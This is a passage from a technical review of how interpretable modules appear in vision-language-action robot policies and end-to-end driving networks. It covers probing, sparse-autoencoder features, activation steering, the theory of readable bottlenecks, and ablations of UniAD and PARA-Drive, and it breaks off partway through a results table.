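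Other results show that π0.5 uses little of the instruction's meaning. It did the task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to. With an empty instruction, it succeeded 31.6% of the time on tasks where the scene usually makes the goal clear, but only 5.8% of the time where several goals were possible. Changing the name of the object in the instruction had no significant effect on where the gripper ended up.

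The expert also contains information about the goal. A probe could identify the goal from the expert's last layer 62.6% of the time, compared with a peak of 76.4% in the vision-language part. To test whether the expert separates goal from movement, the researchers copied only 20 of its 1,024 directions, those that best identified the goal, from one task into another. The arm usually still completed its own task, which they took as evidence of separation. But copying 15 directions linked to movement had equally little effect, so the test can't distinguish goal directions from movement directions.

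π0.5's designers also built in the boundary between its two parts. Only the vision-language part receives the instruction and only the expert outputs movement, so some division of labour was certain before training began. A split that appeared inside a single network would be stronger evidence that policies form these two modules on their own.

### Words and movements in a single network

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked inside two such networks, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. Both output movements as special tokens that share a vocabulary with ordinary words. Part of each layer, called the feed-forward part, outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron:

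FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its fixed vector. The researchers converted each vector into a list of the tokens it makes more likely, which gives a rough label for the neuron. If the list contains "slow" and similar words, the neuron may be related to slow movement.

Movement tokens were most common in the last layer but appeared in every layer, whereas they should appear only in later layers if the network computed the goal first and then the movement. Häon and colleagues concluded that there is no hard transition from task to control. Fewer than a quarter of the neurons switched to predicting movements during robot training, and many of the others kept recognisable word meanings.

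The team then fixed the activations of 10 or 20 neurons at a high value while OpenVLA carried out long tasks in simulation. Neurons labelled "fast" made the gripper move 27.73% farther on average than neurons labelled "slow". Activating only the "up" neurons in late layers had about twelve times as much effect as activating only those in early layers. So movement tokens appear throughout the network, but the neurons that can change the movement are concentrated towards the end. The shift is gradual, so any line between a goal module and a movement module would be arbitrary.

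### Steering with a probe

A probe can also tell researchers how far to push the activations. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, first fit a linear probe with weights W to a layer's average activations. If its reading, ξ̂, is below a required minimum ξ_min, they add the smallest change that brings it up to the minimum:

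u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖²

For example, if the probe reads a lift of 12 centimetres and the minimum is 20, adding u raises the reading by exactly 8 centimetres. The robot may not move accordingly, so the researchers also measured what it did. The table compares their method on π0.5 with rewording the instruction and with the word-labelled neurons of Häon and colleagues. The bottle task ran in simulation, 100 times per method, and the other tasks ran on a real arm, 50 times each.

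| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Word-labelled neurons | Probe-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The word-labelled neurons made the bottle grasp worse, which is a reason not to trust labels based only on a list of words. In the blender and oven tasks, the team counted handling the chosen object as success and did not test whether the robot finished the job. The method also made the robot lift objects higher or lower. Limiting the arm's commands did this well too, so an engineer who only wants to cap the height doesn't need to look inside the network.

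These edits suggest that the policies don't fully separate goal from movement. Buurmeijer and colleagues fit their probes to the vision-language part, yet the edits changed how the arm grasped and lifted objects as well as which object it chose. Across the four models they tested, the probes recovered the gripper's position well from this part, with an R² of at least 0.81, and the upcoming movement less well. Several of the models receive the robot's position as an input, which makes the position easier to recover. OpenVLA doesn't, so its position information must come from the camera image.

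A direction such as "lift height" may not count as one part either. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that a robot's actions change the quantity that the probe measures. Suppose ψ is the height of a cup, x the current state and u a planned series of actions. They want to read the future height as

ψ(after u) ≈ λ(x) · γ(u)

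where λ(x) is the network's representation and γ(u) is a probe direction that depends on the plan. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, a representation with this property exists for any required accuracy and any finite set of quantities. The proof doesn't show that training finds one, though linear probes and edits on OpenVLA-OFT performed competitively with more flexible methods. In this theory, "future height of the cup" has a different probe direction for every plan, and the direction for steering it can change with the state of the robot. Researchers who count directions would then find many parts where a person has only one concept.

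Predictions about the future would be a third candidate module, alongside the goal and the movement. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) represented each state of the scene as a vector, called an embedding, and took the difference between successive states. Probes recovered these differences better from OpenVLA's activations than from the embeddings alone. The researchers interpret this as an internal world model, and results from an earlier training checkpoint hint that it develops over time. But they did not change the predictions to see whether the arm would behave differently. The network could contain information about what happens next because it has already begun to choose the next action.

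### Features for grasping and carrying

Probes only find quantities that researchers think to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) instead used an autoencoder to extract features from π0.5 and OpenVLA, then inspected a random sample of 120 by hand. They could interpret 95, meaning that the feature's activity coincided with a recognisable event or visual state.

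Most of these features did little to explain how the policy handles a new scene. The researchers labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised, then fit a formula to classify the rest. It classifies a feature as general if it is active in many recorded episodes and switches on in short bursts, and as memorised if it stays on throughout a few similar episodes.

| Policy and training data | Layers | Features in use | General | Memorised |
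|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 4 | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (real robots, more varied tasks) | 4 | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 5 | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

The formula is crude because it labels a feature as memorised if the feature responds to something general but rare, so the true share of general features is probably somewhat higher. The comparison between datasets is more reliable than the absolute figures, and it suggests that varied training data produces more reusable parts. Blocking the expert's training errors from changing the vision-language part may also help, but the effect was small. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) later used the same statistics to compare VLA models with policies that also generate an imagined future.

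The general features in π0.5 correspond to stages of a task. One is active when the gripper is lined up above an object, another during grasping and placing, a third while the arm carries the object, and a fourth near the end of the task. Swann and colleagues amplified two of them on three tasks each, and in both cases the arm's behavior matched the feature's label. When they amplified the alignment feature, the arm hovered above the object and didn't pick it up. When they amplified the carrying feature, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way.

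Both features are also in the vision-language part, although "lined up above the object" is closer to a stage of the movement than to a goal. These were good cases, and many other features with clear names had little or no predictable effect when the researchers amplified them.

### Features that change when the task changes stage

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) starts from events in the robot's movement, rather than naming features first and testing them later. The method approximates the gripper's path with the fewest straight segments that stay close to it. The corners between segments often mark a grasp, a lift or a release. The method groups similar corners within each task, then ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at those moments.

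The researchers set the top-ranked features to zero one at a time. In OpenVLA, this lowered average success from 68.0% to 48.8%, while zeroing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Zeroing the features that ranked highest by amount of activity, regardless of events, lowered success by only about 4 points. The timing of a feature's activity was therefore a better guide to its importance than the amount.

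In π0.5's vision-language part, zeroing top-ranked features lowered average success by no more than 3 points under any ranking. In the action expert, zeroing one top-ranked feature reduced success from 96.4% to near zero in almost every case, whichever ranking had picked it. Zeroing random features in the expert lowered success by 1 to 23 points. This difference between the two parts doesn't show what either one does, because the expert sits directly before the output, where errors have less chance of being corrected.

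The researchers also checked whether a feature chosen for one task mattered more for that task than for others. For both OpenVLA and π0.5's expert, the drops on that task and on the others were nearly identical. The features thus seem to be part of calculations shared by many tasks, so a name such as "releases the bowl" would be too narrow.

Smaller changes were more informative. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one expert feature by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher and still succeeded in all 30 runs. Changing another feature, on a different task, added 7.2 centimetres, and the robot succeeded in all 20 runs. The first feature came from the random sample rather than the ranking, which suggests that the ranking misses some useful features. When a real arm was told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing features in the expert's last tested layer moved the gripper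 farther from the right colour. The team limited the strength of these edits because slightly stronger ones could make the arm unstable.

### Removing one feature often changes nothing

In the larger study by Grant and colleagues, removing a single feature usually had no effect. They identified features associated with named concepts, such as "open" or "bowl", removed them one at a time and measured success on each task. Success did not change in 28% of concept and task combinations for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT.

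Large drops in success were also common. At most layers of π0.5's expert and of the equivalent part in GR00T, at least 40% of removals lowered success by 50 points or more. It is hard to tell what a feature does in either case, because a removal that changes nothing reveals no function, and one that stops the robot from working altogether is consistent with almost any function.

The researchers attribute the lack of effect to redundancy, with several features carrying the same concept. Suppose two features each send a signal of 1 when the gripper should close, and the gripper closes if the total exceeds 0.5. Removing either feature leaves a total of 1, so the gripper still closes, but removing both stops it. A researcher who removed one feature at a time would count no parts for closing the gripper, while she would count two using probes and one if she counted by function. Small networks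 that learned addition twice raised a similar problem, but each copy handled a different pair of numbers, so removing a single copy revealed its role.

To find redundant pairs, researchers would have to remove features two at a time. An autoencoder eight times as wide as π0.5's expert has 8,192 features per layer, which form about 33.5 million pairs. Testing each pair once, at a single layer, would take about 80 times as many runs as the whole study. Testing groups of three or more would take far more runs.

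Redundancy is one possible explanation. Others are that the policy doesn't use the feature, that the feature's name is wrong, or that the measure is too coarse, since a robot that lifts a bowl six centimetres higher still counts as successful. Dictionary size also matters, because a larger dictionary can divide one function among several features, so that each matters less. Jin and colleagues used only 1,024 features for each layer of the expert, while Grant and colleagues used four to eight times as many features as the layer had dimensions. The smaller dictionary may be part of the reason its top-ranked features were so often indispensable, though the ranking also favoured the most active ones.

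### How many parts can a person understand?

At the coarsest level, policies such as π0.5 have two parts with understandable names, and OpenVLA-OFT has one. From the name "holds the instruction", an engineer can predict what happens when researchers remove or restore the signal from the words, but not that edits to the same part will change the grasp or the height of a lift. The name "generates the movement" is as uninformative here as it was for π0's expert, and both parts are far too large to check by hand. Only "holds the instruction" passes even the causal part of the working test, and only for the instruction.

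At an intermediate level of detail, researchers have found about six controls whose effects match their names: speed, lift height, type of grasp, choice of object, lining up above an object and carrying it to its destination. These controls are useful for adjusting a robot, but they don't divide the network into parts, since several could share the same neurons. Together they also leave most of the calculation unexplained, so an engineer can't use them to trace a decision from the camera image to the motor command.

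The number of individual features that count as modules depends on which conditions they must meet. Layer 5 of π0.5's vision-language part, trained on LIBERO, has 2,044 features in use. Swann and colleagues could interpret 18 of the 20 they sampled, which suggests that about 1,800 are interpretable. They used a formula to classify 32 as general, described four of those in detail, and confirmed the names of two by steering. Nobody has traced how the earlier layers compute those two or how the later layers use them, so none of the 2,044 meets all the conditions.

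## Does theory predict that forced decomposition helps or hurts?

Researchers have found few human-readable parts in trained driving networks and robot policies. Engineers could build a network in which every decision must pass through such parts. A short mathematical argument shows that this constraint can't raise the best performance a network could achieve and may lower it. But training seldom reaches that best performance, and several theorists argue that readable parts make a good network easier to learn.

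### What a readable interface can lose

Let x stand for everything the sensors record, and m(x) for a readable summary of it, such as a list of nearby objects. If m(x) is a bottleneck, the planner chooses its action from m(x) alone. Any such planner is also a policy on x, namely "compute m(x), then do what the planner does". The policies on x therefore include every policy on m(x) and many others, so the best of them is at least as good:

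lowest expected cost using x ≤ lowest expected cost using m(x)

The two costs are equal only if all inputs with the same summary m(x) also share a best action. For example, the summary can leave out the colour of a pedestrian's coat but must include that she has started to run.

Suppose the camera image leaves a 0.4 probability that a pedestrian is in the road. A collision costs 100 and needless braking costs 5. The expected costs are:

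- braking: 0.6 × 5 = 3
- driving on: 0.4 × 100 = 40

The car should brake, but if the perception module passes on only detections with a probability above 0.5, the planner receives no detection of the pedestrian and drives on, which raises the loss by 37. If the module instead passes on "pedestrian, 0.4", the planner brakes and there is no added loss. A person can read that message just as easily, so the added loss comes from the threshold, not from making the message readable.

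A planner designed with the threshold in mind would hardly do better. Suppose that among frames with no reported pedestrian, 99% have a pedestrian probability of 0.001 and 1% have a probability of 0.4. Braking on all of them gives an expected loss of about 5 per frame, while driving on gives 0.50, so the best planner without access to the probabilities drives on. With the probabilities, it could brake on only the risky 1%, reducing the expected loss to 0.13.

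A yes-or-no interface can also be lossless if its threshold is right. Here braking is better whenever the probability exceeds 5/105, or about 0.05. But the right threshold depends on the costs. If a lorry is close behind and needless braking costs 50, the threshold rises to one third. An interface that passes on the probability works in both cases without being changed.

A planner needs more than probabilities. A pipeline's 3D boxes omit a pedestrian's gaze, and the position estimate in Levine and colleagues' robot experiment was too coarse for many of the tasks. Engineers can add each missing quantity to the interface, but eventually it will contain too many for anyone to trace a decision through it.

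The inequality applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. In the brake-light example, the car drives better with the dashboard covered, even though the network receives less information. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that its planner, BevAD, also drives better in simulation with a moderately compressed interface. That interface consists of latent features, so a bottleneck can help even if people can't read it.

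### Testing for rare failures

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue for readable modules on the grounds that cars must fail extremely rarely. Both authors lead Mobileye, which sells modular driving systems, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a finished system fails on a share ε of inputs or on 2ε. Even at the higher rate, a failure occurs on average only once in about 1/(2ε) examples, so with far fewer examples she will probably see none in either case. Validation therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and the authors expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

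Their solution is to describe a failure as several events that must all happen together. In their example, the car hits another vehicle only if its detector misses a vehicle and that vehicle is in a dangerous position. Let z₁ to z_T be such events, and suppose that the earlier events multiply the probability of the next one by at most c. Then

P(failure) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The engineer can measure each event separately without having to observe the combined failure. If she tests a million examples and none of the three events occurs, the paper's formula bounds the failure rate at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 95% confidence. If she can observe only failures of the whole system, the same million examples give a bound of about 10⁻⁵.

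Almost all of this gain depends on c being small. If a camera detector and a radar detector each miss one vehicle in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a million. If half of the misses have a shared cause, such as an unusually shaped trailer, both miss it once in 2,000, and c is 500. To measure c, an engineer would have to observe these rare joint failures, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua justify their assumption by arguing that a vehicle straight ahead is close and easy to detect, and that unusual vehicles are more often at the roadside. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements.

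The probabilities also multiply only when a failure requires every event. In a chain of perception, prediction and planning, one bad stage can be enough, so the failure probabilities roughly add. The proof is an argument for redundancy. Engineers could get some redundancy from two end-to-end networks with different sensors, if either could stop the car. They would again have to assume that the two seldom fail together.

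The bound for the whole system has an extra term for accidents that happen even though every module works. The paper assumes this term is close to zero and gives a burst tyre as an example. Part of the Tempe crash belongs in this term, because the one-second delay before hard braking worked as its designers intended.

### How many more examples does end-to-end training need?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wrote that an end-to-end system might need exponentially more examples than a modular one. Recent theory on language models that write out their reasoning allows a more direct comparison between training on the result of every step in a T-step task and training on only the final answer.

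With every step in the data, the number of examples needed does not grow with T, as *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves for a broad class of step rules. With only final answers, the number grows at most in proportion to T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes worst cases where it does grow that fast. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit that links the two, for a chain of M steps:

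examples with final answers only ≤ (40M/ε) × (1 + examples with every step, at error ε/24)

For five steps and an error of 1%, the factor in front is 20,000. This is an upper bound, and it grows only linearly with the number of steps. But the 1/ε makes it a weak guarantee for a car that can be allowed to fail only once in a million decisions.

These theorems don't refute the exponential gap, which came from assuming that failures are nearly independent. They also apply only loosely to driving, because they assume that one rule produces every step, while perception and planning are different tasks.

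Supervising the steps can even make learning harder. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task whose first step depends on D arbitrary yes-or-no values. No learner can be sure of getting this step even roughly right from fewer than D/2 examples. But after the second step the answer is always the same, so learning the final answer takes no examples. Readable targets therefore save examples only if they are close to what the decision requires. A driving module that had to name the make of every car, for example, would need a lot of data to learn something that hardly affects braking.

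### When the training signal disappears

Training can fail even with enough examples. It follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights reduce the error fastest. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) presents a task where the gradient contains almost no useful information. Each example consists of k small images, each showing a line that slopes up (+1) or down (−1). The network must output the product of the k labels. One subnetwork turns each image into a single score, and another combines the scores.

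When the researchers trained the network on the product alone, it learned the task with one or two images but made no progress in 20,000 training steps with three or more. When they also supplied the slope of each line as a target for the image subnetwork, the network learned the task within 2,500 steps for every number of images they tried.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the image subnetwork's accuracy rises from 55% to 60%. With one image, the final answer improves by the same five points. With three images, the accuracy of the product rises only from 50.05% to 50.4%, so a better slope detector barely improves the final answer. For an idealised version of the task, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the gradient's dependence on the correct slope rule shrinks exponentially with k. They also measured the real gradients at the start of training and found an extremely small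 signal-to-noise ratio from k = 3 onward. They conclude that training failed because the gradients were uninformative, not because it got stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the result worse.

Both versions of the network had the same narrow interface of one score per image, and the labels made the difference. The experiment therefore supports adding training targets but is not evidence for narrowing the interface. The task is also unusually hard, because knowing two of the three slopes reveals nothing about the product. In driving, by contrast, a car may need a green light, an empty crossing and a gap in traffic to cross a junction, but each of these makes driving on more likely even when the network can't yet detect the others, so the network can learn them one at a time.

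Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, chained copies of a tiny module that has to reproduce each of ten possible inputs after passing it through four hidden units. Training time grew about tenfold with each added copy. With five copies, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. When he stacked four copies on a digit classifier, the whole network failed to learn, even if the classifier started with well-trained filters.

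He also trained a simulated robot that had to commit to five moves in advance. One module, the world model, learned how the world responds to moves, and another chose the moves. When he trained them together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the others, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoids penalties but never reaches the goal. Both modules learned reliably when he trained the world model first, on random moves, and then the other module.

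Glasmachers calls his examples somewhat contrived, and his stacks lack the shortcut connections that help signals get through modern deep networks. They are also awkward evidence for forced decomposition, because each module is itself a bottleneck, and gradient descent could not train the chain of narrow interfaces all at once. The improvement came from training the modules in sequence.

Driving researchers already do this without leaving a readable interface in the final network. Holtz and colleagues first train BevAD's perception to detect objects, then add planning. Reinforcement learning directly from images required too much compute for Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), so in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* they trained a small teacher that receives the positions of vehicles, lanes and traffic lights. A larger student network then drove from simulated images, and the teacher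 supplied the right path for each situation the student got into. Finally, they adapted only the student's perception to real images. The student scored 38.5 in a closed-loop simulator, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. The readable inputs were used only during training, and the finished planner receives latent features.

### Does more data remove the benefit?

If readable parts help learning but lose information, the better design depends on the amount of data, n. In a simple model, the avoidable error of the two designs falls like this:

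- unrestricted network: A n⁻ᵃ
- network with a readable bottleneck: B n⁻ᵃ + L

Here B is smaller than A because the labelled parts speed up learning, and L is the permanent loss from the interface. The design with the bottleneck has lower error at first, and the curves cross when (A − B) n⁻ᵃ = L. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of about 0.4 for the path error of a driving network. With that exponent, halving L multiplies the data needed to reach the crossing by 5.7. A somewhat better interface could therefore keep a readable design ahead until there is much more data.

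No scaling study has measured both curves on the same task, but the studies do show how far driving networks keep improving with data.

Naumann and colleagues trained a plain camera-to-path network on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the open-loop error at the end of a three-second path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. They estimated that a further 5% reduction would take another 273,000 hours. The network's size caused part of the slowdown, since a version with a larger image encoder matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours.

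In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model based on PARA-Drive on up to 4 million demonstrations, with maps, objects and motion forecasts as auxiliary tasks. Each doubling of the data cut path error by about 12%. For two rare kinds of manoeuvre, doubling their share of the data without changing the total amount reduced the error by 10% to 17%.

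The largest study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), comes from the driverless taxi company Waymo and used 447,000 hours of driving. Its planner receives no images, only readable perception outputs such as the positions of road users, lane geometry and the state of traffic lights. The planner's error kept falling with more training compute but seemed to approach a floor, and the researchers suspect that the perception interface may contribute to it. That contribution would be the L in the formula. But the fit by Naumann and colleagues also has a floor, and their network has no readable interface, so some of the floor must come from elsewhere, such as human drivers behaving differently in the same situation.

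**Closed-loop results.** These are less regular, and the studies use different simulators and scores, so only the trend within each row is comparable.

| Study | What the planner receives | Trend in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | latent camera features | no gain after 256 hours; about 1 km between failures |
| Zheng and colleagues | mainly latent BEV features, with auxiliary tasks beside them | navigation keeps improving; safety gains slow between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations |
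| Baniodeh and colleagues | readable perception outputs | failures keep falling as compute grows |
| Jeon and colleagues, imitation model | readable positions and roads | levels off near 20,000 scenes |
| Holtz and colleagues, one predicted path | latent BEV features | slows after about 8,000 scenes |
| Holtz and colleagues, paths sampled by diffusion | latent BEV features | still improving at the largest dataset |

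Readable inputs don't explain which planners level off, since some planners with them level off and others don't, and the same is true of planners without them. The two planners from Holtz and colleagues share an interface but differ in their output. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that predicts a single path tends towards the average, which leads into the obstacle. A diffusion planner turns random noise into a path and can produce one that passes on either side.

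Naumann and colleagues' result also comes from a narrow test of two highway scenarios with little traffic. They attribute it partly to the compounding errors of imitation learning, which more recordings of good driving do little to prevent, whether or not the network has readable modules.

More training of the wrong kind can make a car more dangerous. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), further open-loop training raised one driving model's pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop tests from 0.356 to 0.749. Closed-loop training brought it down to 0.123. One of the other two models in the study followed a different pattern.

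Extra training targets, by contrast, can still help when there is a lot of data. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) trained driving VLA models on up to 70 million frames, with and without the extra task of predicting camera images. In open-loop tests at the largest scale, the task reduced path error by 29% in one model and 4% in another, and collisions by 20% and 16%. Open-loop results at 700,000 frames were mixed. The extra targets were images rather than labelled objects, and the models normally skip the image prediction while driving, so a network can get this kind of help without human concepts or a bottleneck.

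### What each argument predicts for the experiments

The arguments lead to different expectations about what happens when engineers change an otherwise identical network.

| Change | If lost information matters most | If difficulty of learning matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Train readable outputs beside a planner that keeps its latent features | little change | better driving, especially with little data |
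| Switch those side outputs off after training | no change | no change, because they have already shaped the features |
| Let the planner use only the readable outputs | worse driving, especially if the outputs are coarse | equal or better driving, if engineers label the parts and train them in sequence |
| Pass probabilities instead of yes-or-no detections | much of the loss disappears | little change |
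| Add much more data | the loss remains | the benefit shrinks |

Comparing a finished pipeline with a finished end-to-end network can't separate these effects, because the two usually also differ in labels, size and training data. The robot experiment by Levine and colleagues came closer to separating them, because two of its versions had separately trained vision and differed mainly in what the controller received. That comparison isolates the effect of lost information fairly well, but only for one coarse interface and one amount of data. For driving, the informative experiment would keep the labels and the network fixed, vary only what the planner receives, and repeat the closed-loop test at several dataset sizes.

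## What happens to driving when modules and their connections are removed or made readable?

Engineers can add readable parts to a driving network in three ways. They can make the network output things a person can read while it drives, such as boxes around other cars. They can use these outputs only as extra targets during training. Or they can make them a bottleneck, so that the planner receives nothing else. The drawbacks differ widely, and the most careful measurements come from researchers who took apart a single network, UniAD.

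### UniAD's parts and links

UniAD (2023) first turns images from the cameras around the car into BEV features, a grid of latent numbers laid out as if seen from above. Several modules work from this grid. Mapping marks lane dividers, road edges and crossings. Motion prediction tracks other road users and forecasts a path for each. Occupancy prediction forecasts which grid cells those road users will fill. The planner produces the car's own path.

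A person can view the output of every module in UniAD, but the modules mostly send each other latent queries, vectors that each represent one object or one piece of the map. Mapping sends its queries to motion prediction, which sends its own to occupancy prediction and the planner. The planner also receives the BEV features directly, so no readable output is a bottleneck. Only the occupancy module passes on a readable result, which an optimiser uses to shift the planner's proposed path away from cells the module expects to be full.

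### Cutting the links

In *PARA-Drive* (2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues removed these links one at a time and tried new ones. They tested each version in open loop on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in real traffic. They first had to fix the existing collision check, which used a coarse grid and ignored the direction the car was facing. It found collisions in 0.38% of the positions that the human drivers had driven through. With a finer grid and the car's correct heading, this figure fell to zero.

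The table shows how often the car would have hit another road user if it had followed its planned path, and how far that path lay from the human driver's. Both figures are averages over the next three seconds.

| Version | Collisions | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.40% | 0.83 m |
| without the link from mapping to motion prediction | 0.30% | 0.75 m |
| without the occupancy optimiser | 0.16% | 0.74 m |
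| without either (the "improved baseline") | 0.13% | 0.53 m |
| baseline without the link from motion to occupancy prediction | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| baseline without the link from motion prediction to the planner | 0.20% | 0.57 m |
| baseline with the readable map sent to the planner | 0.12% | 0.56 m |
| baseline with the readable map sent to motion prediction | 0.63% | 0.92 m |

Cutting two of the links, one involving map queries and the other an optimiser, improved the plans. Weng and colleagues explain that the map queries came from an early, noisy stage of the mapping module. The optimiser was not part of training and often produced zigzag paths when several objects were nearby.

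Cutting the link from motion prediction to the planner raised the collision rate from 0.13% to 0.20%. The validation set has about 6,000 frames, so that is roughly twelve collisions instead of eight at each point in time, which could easily be chance. The jump to 0.63% in the last row is too large to be chance. Training must have made poor use of the extra map information, but the paper doesn't explain why.

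PARA-Drive, the design that came out of these tests, has no links between modules. Its planner uses the BEV features, and the other modules run in parallel with it. It scored 0.17% and 0.56 metres.

These results are open-loop, a limit the paper notes. In later tests, PARA-Drive's advantage over UniAD almost disappears. On NAVSIM, which checks planned paths against rules, Holtz and colleagues list PARA-Drive at 84.0 out of 100 and UniAD at 83.4. The links between UniAD's modules therefore look unnecessary, but there is only weak evidence that they do harm.

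### Removing the training targets

In PARA-Drive, mapping, motion prediction and occupancy prediction can affect the plan only by shaping the bird's-eye-view features during training. Weng and colleagues measured this effect by dropping the three tasks one at a time. They also checked how often the planned path left the road and how often it was in a different lane from the human driver's.

| Training tasks beside planning | Collisions | Path error | Off the road | Wrong lane |
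|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| no mapping | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| no occupancy prediction | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| no motion prediction | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% | 4.49% |
| no occupancy prediction, but motion queries sent to the planner | 0.14% | 0.55 m | 0.38% | 0.82% |
| no motion prediction, but occupancy queries sent to the planner | 0.25% | 0.60 m | 0.80% | 1.33% |

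Readable training targets helped this network. Collisions tripled without occupancy prediction. Removing mapping caused no similar rise in collisions, and path error fell slightly, but the car chose the wrong lane two and a half times as often. A researcher who measured only collisions and path error would have missed the benefit of mapping.

The damage also gives some evidence of how separate the modules are. Removing mapping impaired lane choice but not collision avoidance, as the module's name suggests. Removing occupancy prediction impaired both, and the car left the road 13 times as often, even though the occupancy module forecasts road users, not road edges. This is a one-way dissociation, which is weaker evidence for separate modules than a double dissociation. The occupancy task seems to have improved the BEV features in general.

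Occupancy and motion prediction also overlap, since both forecast where other road users will go. The last two rows show that the network needs only one of them, provided that one sends its queries to the planner. An engineer who wants fewer modules can therefore drop either a training task or a link and keep the other.

Holtz and colleagues reached a different conclusion in closed loop. Their planner, BevAD, builds on PARA-Drive but keeps only object detection as an extra task. In their first tests, the other tasks slowed training considerably without demonstrably improving driving. They give no figures for those tests, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the closed loop, the simulator or their stronger pretrained image network.

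### Taking modules out in closed loop

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, removed modules from UniAD and from VAD, a similar but faster network. They tested the networks on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The simulator normally pauses while a network computes. Ji and colleagues kept it running, and the car held its last command until the next one was ready. UniAD made only 2.3 decisions per second in this setup.

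| Removed | UniAD driving score | VAD driving score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30.7 | 31.9 |
| occupancy prediction | 35.9 | (has none) |
| mapping | 32.2 | 21.5 |
| motion prediction | 28.8 | 19.7 |
| occupancy prediction and mapping | 34.3 | |
| motion prediction and mapping | 26.9 | |
| occupancy and motion prediction | 17.2 | |
| all of them | 16.8 | 17.6 |

UniAD's occupancy prediction module is readable, but UniAD drove better without it, mainly because the module causes delays. Its forecasts trigger an optimiser that moves the planned path away from obstacles, and each run takes more than 150 milliseconds. The delay therefore comes when something is in front of the car, which is when it does the most harm. In a separate test with a steady delay, UniAD's score rose from 33.5 at two decisions per second to 40.6 at 24.

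The results from Ji and colleagues agree with the open-loop results in *PARA-Drive* more than Ji and colleagues suggest when they contrast the two and stress the damage from removing motion prediction. Removing only motion prediction from UniAD lowered its score by 1.9 points, which could be noise, since Holtz and colleagues report that repeated runs of their own planner vary by one to two points. Removing only occupancy prediction raised the score by 5.2 points. If the two effects simply added up, removing both modules would leave a score of about 34, but the actual score was 17.2. Each module can substitute for the other, as in the open-loop tests, and the car drives badly only when both are removed. VAD has no occupancy module to compensate, which may be why removing motion prediction lowered its score by more than a third.

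Removing the mapping module also affected the overall score and a specific fault differently. UniAD's score rose slightly, but 55% of the remaining collisions were with fixed structures, a far larger share than in the other versions. This is one of the few cases in driving where removing a module has caused, in closed loop, the kind of fault an engineer would predict from its name.

### Networks with fewer labels or merged modules

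If the extra tasks help because they produce better features, targets that need less labeling might work as well as detailed maps and 3D boxes. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) tests this idea with a network called UAD. The network divides the space around the car into 90 sectors of four degrees each and learns to predict which of them contain an object. An existing image detector supplies the training labels, so nobody has to label the driving data in 3D. UAD also learns to predict how each sector's features will change over the next few seconds.

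| UAD's training targets | Collisions | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| human path only | 2.43% | 3.18 m |
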